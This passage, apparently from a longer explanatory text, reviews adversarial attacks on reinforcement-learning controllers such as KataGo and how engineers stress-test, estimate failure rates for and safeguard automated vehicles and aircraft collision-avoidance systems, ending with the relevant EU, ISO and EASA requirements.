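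In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. A different adversary had won 27% against the December network, so the higher figure doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With at least some search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the final version lost to them in only a few percent of games. But the last adversary, trained against that final version, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536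 visits.

The Atari adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, had never played against the intermediate versions. It also started from a version without the cyclic pattern, yet it developed a cyclic attack. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. Its low win rate at 4,096 visits shows that the nine rounds protected KataGo when it searched deeply, at least against this adversary.

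The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The convolutional network processes the board in small patches, so it might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on long rings, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, and they estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained adversary won 78% even at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network can't be the only cause of the vulnerability.

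Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may settle on a flawed way of judging groups because no copy exploits the flaw, much as the cars in the earlier example settle on all giving way on the same side.

Self-play may not be the whole explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other, a newer defence called ResTNet, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The original cyclic adversary then played 720 games against each, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network, which had not learned by self-play, and in 24% against ResTNet.

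The improvement is large, but it shows resistance only to an old attack, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to ResTNet. KataGo's own defended networks also beat this adversary, but then lost to retrained versions of it.

### What carries over from Go to machines

Wind doesn't adapt to the controller as a trained adversary does. If a drone crashes only after one particular sequence of 20 gusts, each from the left or the right, an adversary could produce that sequence in every episode, while random gusts would produce it in about one in a million (2²⁰) sequences. As with generated traffic, the failure rate under attack therefore doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. The analogy with Go is closer where someone might exploit a weakness on purpose, for example by falsifying a power grid's sensor readings or by cutting in front of automated cars because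 they always brake.

The Go attackers also had unusual access. They could run the defended network as often as they liked, and it stayed fixed while they trained. A power grid operator can restrict access to its controller, and could update the controller during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that update in this way but did not test any.

In other respects, Go should be easier to defend. The simulator is exact because the rules fully define the game. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas an automated vehicle can meet hazards that nobody has modelled. KataGo also plays far better than any human, and in principle it could resist attacks without playing worse in ordinary games, unlike the image networks that became less accurate after adversarial training.

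KataGo also differs from the braking controller in the earlier example because it can search thousands of positions before a move, while the controller acts every tenth of a second on its network's output alone. The win rates at low search settings may therefore be the better guide for such controllers. However, a car that detects trouble can often slow down or stop, and a Go player has no comparable way to limit the damage.

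Repairing known failures may not repair the underlying weakness, and this is the finding most likely to apply beyond Go. After more than a year of training on cyclic positions, KataGo still misjudged rings with a slightly different shape or a different group inside. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally easily. The weakness existed before the adversary exposed it. Stoler and colleagues had the same concern about cars trained and tested on traffic from a single generator. If engineers add a failure to the training set and rerun the same test, a pass shows only that the controller now handles that case. A new search for failures in the repaired controller provides much better evidence.

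The Go results also contain some good news for machines whose hazards don't adapt. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. That collection is difficult to build, because in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

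### Testing one kind of robustness against another kind of disruption

A machine may face conditions further from its training than a repaired Go program does, because the Go program still plays by the same rules against the same kind of opponent. For example, a machine trained to cope with false sensor readings may then face a heavier load. Robust Gymnasium, a set of more than sixty tasks by Gu and colleagues, could test how well a controller handles such a change. Researchers can disrupt a task's observations, rewards, actions or dynamics, either at random or through an adversary. They can do so at every step or only occasionally, and can combine several kinds of disruption.

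Gu and colleagues make little use of this capacity to test transfer in their published experiments. Most of the experiments apply the same disruption in training and testing, and others train with none. For example, PPO's performance on the half-cheetah robot fell quickly as random noise in its readings or actions increased, especially when it had trained without noise.

One relevant comparison pits RSC against ATLA, which trains a controller alongside an adversary that falsifies readings. A robot arm had to open a door while the door's distance and handle height varied together. ATLA's results were less stable than RSC's, but RSC's developers designed it for misleading correlations of this kind, and both methods trained with the varying door. The result suggests that resistance to false readings is a poor substitute for a method designed for the disruption at hand, but the comparison didn't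 test transfer to an unfamiliar disruption.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Wang and Liu used Overcooked, a cooking game in which a single controller moves two characters who make and serve onion soup. Before an episode began, they made up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The readings were accurate and the rules of the game stayed the same, but the kitchen was in a state the controller had rarely or never seen.

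An attack program calculated which changes would most alter the controller's usual actions. The table gives the averages of Wang and Liu's separate scores for the study's six kitchen layouts. RADIAL is one of the methods from the earlier comparison of defences against false readings.

| Training method | Standard kitchen | Changes made at random | Changes chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
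| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes alone reduced the ordinary controller's score by almost 90%, so the weakness matters even without an attacker. RADIAL transferred a little, scoring higher than ordinary training in both kinds of altered kitchen but a third lower in the standard one. With random changes, it scored only a third as much as training that simply varied the starting state.

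One likely reason is that RADIAL trained the controller to withstand changes of only up to 1/255 in each input, while an onion on a counter probably changes an input from 0 to 1. Training against larger changes might not help, because it could teach the controller to ignore real onions.

Boosted adversarial training, Wang and Liu's own method, has two stages. The first uses supervised learning to keep the controller's actions in altered kitchens fairly close to its actions in the standard one, because an ordinary controller may earn no reward in the altered kitchens. The second continues reinforcement learning from a mixture of standard and altered starting states. The attack program chooses half of the altered states, and the other half are chosen at random.

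This method did best on average in all three conditions, but both it and training with varied starting states used the same kinds of change as the tests. Wang and Liu did not test whether practice with misplaced onions would help against a false reading or a slower character.

One result hints that variety of one kind can help with another. Controllers trained with a diverse set of partners lost less to the attack than controllers trained by ordinary self-play, although the starting kitchen had not varied. After both groups received more self-play training, nearly all of the first group's remaining lead under attack came from a single kitchen layout.

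### Korkmaz's tests on video games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) argues that training against small false readings can make a controller worse at handling other changes to its input. Korkmaz tested controllers for the video games BankHeist and Pong, comparing ordinary training with RADIAL and with a version of Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty. She changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred them, rotated them by up to three degrees, shifted them by a pixel or two, and distorted them with image compression and a change of perspective.

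Her main comparison does not clearly favour either side. Every change except blurring removed at least 88% of the score each controller could lose, so those tests were too severe to separate the methods. Adversarial training sometimes helped under blurring. In BankHeist, the controller trained with the smoothness penalty lost less than 1% of its score, whereas the ordinary controller lost 98%. In Pong, the ordinary controller lost everything, while the controllers trained with the smoothness penalty and with RADIAL lost about 80% and 90% respectively.

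The stronger evidence comes from tests in which she varied the size of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels made an adversarially trained controller's performance collapse almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary controller. These shifts are larger than the three-level budget in the BankHeist tests described earlier, so the results don't contradict any guarantee within such a budget. But they show that performance can collapse just outside it, under a change that a cloud or a new camera setting might cause.

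Korkmaz's explanation is that gradient attacks mainly alter fine detail, while brightness changes affect the whole image smoothly, so training against one may not help with the other. This is plausible, but small perturbation budgets also allow slight uniform changes in brightness, so the size of the change may matter as much as its pattern.

Her later review, *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a related finding that adversarially trained controllers are sensitive to many of the same directions of change as ordinary ones. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) adds that these shared weaknesses make it possible to attack an adversarially trained controller without access to it. As with the rings in Go, the training covered particular attacks without removing the weaknesses they exploited.

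Wang and Liu's results suggest that Korkmaz's conclusion does not hold for all adversarial training. In five of the six kitchens, RADIAL scored higher than ordinary self-play when the attack program chose the changes. It scored lower in the sixth, and its scores under attack were low in all six, so the transfer was real but far too weak to rely on.

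## Testing the trained controller and containing the failures that remain

Ordinary test driving can favour the less safe of two controllers. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, compared two published controllers, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Each follows another car on a simulated motorway and tries to stay two seconds behind it. Neither had crashed in ten simulated hours of earlier tests, in which the lead car carried out planned manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation-trained controller looked safer because it stayed at least 24 metres from the lead car, while the other came within 8 metres.

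The researchers then froze both controllers and trained new adversaries to drive the lead car, with the same limits on acceleration and braking as in the planned tests. Over 50,000 episodes per controller, the adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained controller and 16 with the other. The imitation-trained controller kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the lead car was braking hard. It crashed often even at the speeds it had trained on, while the other controller crashed only when the lead car could drive faster than in training.

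### What a fair test includes

The controller has to stay frozen while a new adversary trains against it, or the results describe a series of different controllers. At one speed setting, Kuutti and colleagues' adversaries trained for 2,500 episodes and first caused a crash with the reinforcement-learning controller after an average of 2,451, so a slightly shorter search might have found nothing. Each training run also tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, and different runs found different ways. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, describe this as a general weakness of searching by reinforcement learning, which tends to exploit known failures and leave much of the space unexplored. A tester should therefore train several adversaries from different starting points, and report their number and how long each one trained.

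Developers should keep some kinds of scenario out of training entirely. Stoler and colleagues' objection to testing on the training adversary also applies to random disturbances. If a drone trained with random winds, testing it on new winds from the same range measures little more than memorisation. A late motor command or a shifted payload would test whether the training helps with disturbances other than wind. The held-out tests also lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions of the controller, because the chosen version may do well only on those tests.

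Baselines should get as many simulated steps and training runs as adversarial training, and as much tuning. One baseline should train with random disturbances of the same size as the adversary's, to show what the trained adversary adds.

Finally, a worst-case score should be reported with a nominal score. Suppose a new method raises the share of the route completed under attack from 40% to 60%, but lowers it in ordinary traffic from 95% to 70%. Measured by average route completion, the change is worthwhile only if more than about 56% of journeys resemble the attack. That threshold might be much lower if the attacks cause serious crashes, so the report should also include collision rates.

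### How many hours without a failure

If a controller fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To demonstrate a rate below one failure per million hours, a tester needs about three million failure-free hours, which would take one machine running continuously 342 years, or a hundred machines about three and a half years.

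A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even a controller that fails on average once per ten million hours, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million hours.

The same formula gives 275 million miles for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the 275 million figure from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. They estimate that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

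Even these totals assume that every hour is an independent sample of future use and that nothing changes. A thousand hours on one motorway provide little evidence about driving in a city centre, and an update to the network produces a new controller that was not tested in the earlier hours. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on overoptimism, because a claim is certainly unjustified if the evidence would be too weak even with the assumptions met. The post also argues that test miles should add to the confidence developers gained from earlier precautions, because nobody builds a car without taking precautions.

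Simulation can supply millions of hours of testing cheaply, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated machine. Random testing in simulation also wastes most of the computation, because failures are rare.

### Searching for the most likely failure

An unrestricted adversary can nearly always cause a crash, for example by swerving into the car at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to cause one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an adversary with a reward that has three parts:

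- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how close the run came to a failure
- log p at every earlier step, where p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the disturbance that the adversary chose

The second part guides the search before it has found any failures. The third steers the adversary toward ordinary behaviour, because adding the logarithms of the moves' probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one crash needs three unusual moves, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another needs a single move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 (natural log −13.8) and the second has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (−9.2), so the adversary learns to cause the second.

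Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. In 18 of 100 encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, following an instruction given when that pilot was still above it.

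The 18% measures how often the search found a near mid-air collision, not how often one would occur without an adversary. When other researchers simulated nearly six million encounters from the same statistical model, without an adversary and with a later version of ACAS X, about one in 5,700 ended in a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the search may also have missed near mid-air collisions in the other 82 encounters.

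Lee and colleagues also ran the search on an old and a new system at once, rewarding the adversary for making the new one fail while the old one stayed safe. This is useful after an update, when engineers mainly want to know what has become worse.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures, more efficiently, than the tree search used in earlier work. Kuutti and colleagues object that the pedestrian would be to blame for most of the collisions it found. A likely crash may not be one that a better controller could avoid, so engineers still have to examine each case. Which failure counts as most likely also depends on how the simulation models behaviour. If the simulated pedestrians hardly ever run, the search will rank a crash with a running pedestrian as unlikely, however often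 it happens on real streets.

### Learning where failures are likely

Uesato and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which starting positions would make a simulated humanoid fall. The finished controller fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions from the same training run, which fell more often. To search for a failure, the algorithm draws many starting positions at random and simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk. They did the same with a simulated racing car. The table gives the number of episodes needed, with medians over five controllers in the first two columns.

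| Task | To find a failure, at random | To find a failure, with predictor | To estimate the rate, at random | To estimate the rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two columns show how many episodes the researchers needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. With the predictor, finding a failure was 198 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but estimating the failure rate was only 14 and 34 times faster. The speedup was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every weak spot, while a search can stop at the first one.

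The predictor also helped choose between controllers. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller. In random testing, 36 never failed, so those tests could not rank them. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

The method relies on the finished controller failing in roughly the same situations as earlier versions did. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor directs testing away from it. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method on a simulated car that had to brake on a road with a patch of different friction. Random testing needed an average of 30,298 episodes to find each of ten failures, about twice as many as training had used, while the predictor needed 24. However, the predictor's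 quality varied a lot with the training process, which they attribute to the controller's uneven progress, since failures from an earlier version may have little to do with the final one. Their alternative fits a probability distribution to the failures found so far and draws new tests from it, which reduced the average to 6. It can update the distribution as testing finds more failures, but it also concentrates tests where failures have already occurred.

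### From failures found to a failure rate

Importance sampling uses dangerous tests to estimate how often a controller fails in ordinary use. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

weight = natural probability of the situation / its probability in the test

Suppose another car cuts in during one journey in 10,000, and the controller crashes in 2% of those journeys and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 2 in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 journeys, half of them with a cut-in, will see about 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 1%. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the corrected rate is

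100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 2 in a million,

which is right. Random testing would need about 50 million journeys to produce 100 crashes.

Now suppose the controller also crashes in one ordinary journey in 100,000, for a reason that nobody suspects, so the true rate is about 12 in a million. The test contains only 5,000 ordinary journeys, so there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the tester again reports 2 in a million. In the other 5% of cases, the test usually includes one such crash, with a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to around 200 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would be correct, but the tester runs the test once and will probably report a rate six times too low.

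Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from testing each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. With the true probabilities in this example, cut-ins would make up only about 0.4% of the tests. But a tester who believed ordinary driving was perfectly safe would, by the same rule, test only cut-ins. The estimate would then also be wrong on average, because importance sampling requires every situation that can cause a failure to have some chance of being tested. Uesato and colleagues' predictor usually overestimates risk, which gives some protection. They also suggest running random tests alongside and using those results if they contain several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

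*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to traffic. The surrounding cars normally follow a model of recorded human driving, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, each occurrence multiplies the run's weight by 0.001.

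Training this network is hampered by the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described, so Feng and colleagues remove the uncritical moments and join the critical ones together before each update. In a related task, where a network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on that task, but the version trained on critical moments learned to cause crashes.

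In simulated natural traffic on a two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in about one in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres. Estimating such a rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs. Feng and colleagues' method needed an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. In their tests, the car crashed in one run in 312, some 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting to correct for this, their results matched those of 234 million runs in natural traffic, within the precision of the tests, for the overall crash rate and for each type of crash. The same test traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model without retraining, about a thousand times faster than testing in natural traffic.

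The largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000-fold, comes from tests of a real car surrounded by simulated traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for random testing. Running 20 million track tests is infeasible, so this comparison was not checked directly, as the simulation results were. With so few tests, the estimates also depend heavily on the network having learned to provoke every important type of crash.

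In one version of Feng and colleagues' method, the network learned from traffic it was controlling, so the training data changed as it improved. The finished test environment underestimated the crash rate, even though the rising number of crashes during training had looked like progress. The researchers solved this by collecting all the training data with a fixed pattern of behaviour. Their tests also cover only the movements of other vehicles on different road layouts, so a correct estimate for that traffic does not measure the risk from fog or a broken sensor. Any errors in the model of human driving also affect the estimate.

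### Overriding dangerous actions

Testing may show that a controller fails too often, or may not settle whether it does. In either case, a runtime safety filter can check each action before the machine carries it out. In one common design, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses as a baseline, the filter checks the controller's possible actions in order of estimated return, highest first, and executes the first that meets a safety condition.

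In this example, the braking car from earlier is travelling at 60 km/h with a pedestrian 18.5 metres ahead. The filter accepts an action only if, after the next tenth of a second, full braking could still stop the car three metres short of the pedestrian. The controller's highest-ranked action is to coast. That would leave 16.8 metres, but the car would need 17.2 (14.2 to stop, plus the margin), so the filter rejects it. The second-ranked action is to brake gently at 2.9 m/s². This also leaves 16.8 metres, but the car is now slightly slower and needs only 16.7, so the filter accepts it. At the next step, only full braking passes.

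The filter's calculation assumes that full braking gives 9.8 m/s². With worn tyres that allow only 8 m/s², the car would use nearly all of the 16.8 metres and stop about ten centimetres from the pedestrian. A designer can assume weaker braking, but the filter will then intervene more often in normal driving. The filter also needs accurate readings. If an attacker makes the pedestrian appear a few metres further away, the filter and the controller will both use the wrong distance. Finally, the filter needs a safe action to choose, and none exists once the car is outside what Li and colleagues call the robust invariant set.

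Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, combined a hand-written rule for the minimum gap between cars with a learned model that predicts traffic several steps ahead. When the model predicts a collision or near miss, the controller loses reward during training. Adding the model improved results in simulated traffic of varying density. The model is useful because a controller that has learned to avoid danger needs fewer emergency interventions, but like the controller, it can be wrong about unfamiliar traffic.

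A filter can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the target is one crash per million hours, and the controller alone makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. The filter then has to catch 99% of those mistakes. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 mistakes, all of them caught, and a failure search can produce that many quickly. But they have to be representative of the mistakes the controller would make in ordinary use, or be weighted to correct for the difference. Multiplying the two separately measured rates also gives the wrong answer if the controller and filter failures have a common cause. If a frozen speed sensor disables both once in 100,000 hours, the combined system can't do better than that, however well each part does in separate tests.

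### Fallback controllers and operating limits

A fallback controller takes over completely when a monitor detects a fault or an unfamiliar situation. It is usually simpler than the main controller, and engineers may be able to verify it thoroughly. For example, it might only keep a car in its lane and bring it to a stop. This approach depends on the monitor detecting the problem in time. At 60 km/h, a car travels more than eight metres during a half-second delay. The fallback controller must also be able to handle the state of the system at handover. A controller verified for straight driving may be useless in a skid, so tests should include handovers from the states in which the main controller fails.

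A person can serve as the fallback, but in the ACAS X encounters a delay had an effect even when pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly. Stopping is another possible fallback, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

Operating limits keep the machine out of conditions in which its safety is unproven. An operator might restrict an automated bus to dry roads and 30 km/h. Halving the speed from 60 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 14.2 metres to 3.5, which leaves more room for every other safeguard to act. Limits also narrow the range of scenarios that the tests have to cover, though the 3/n rule still requires as many failure-free hours within that range. This works only if the machine or its operator can tell when conditions are about to leave the permitted range. If rain starts halfway through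 a journey, the bus needs a safe way to finish or stop, and that manoeuvre has to work on a wet road.

### What current rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also be protected against inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no maximum failure rate.

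Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment have their own approval laws, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

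ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a driving system misjudging an unusual scene. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for example by changing the design or restricting where the system operates. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard requires them to set a criterion for acceptable risk but does not give a number. It is not a law, although regulators and customers can demand compliance.

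The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second guidance paper on machine learning in 2024. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the trained model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the model generalises and responds stably within them. The paper deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance.
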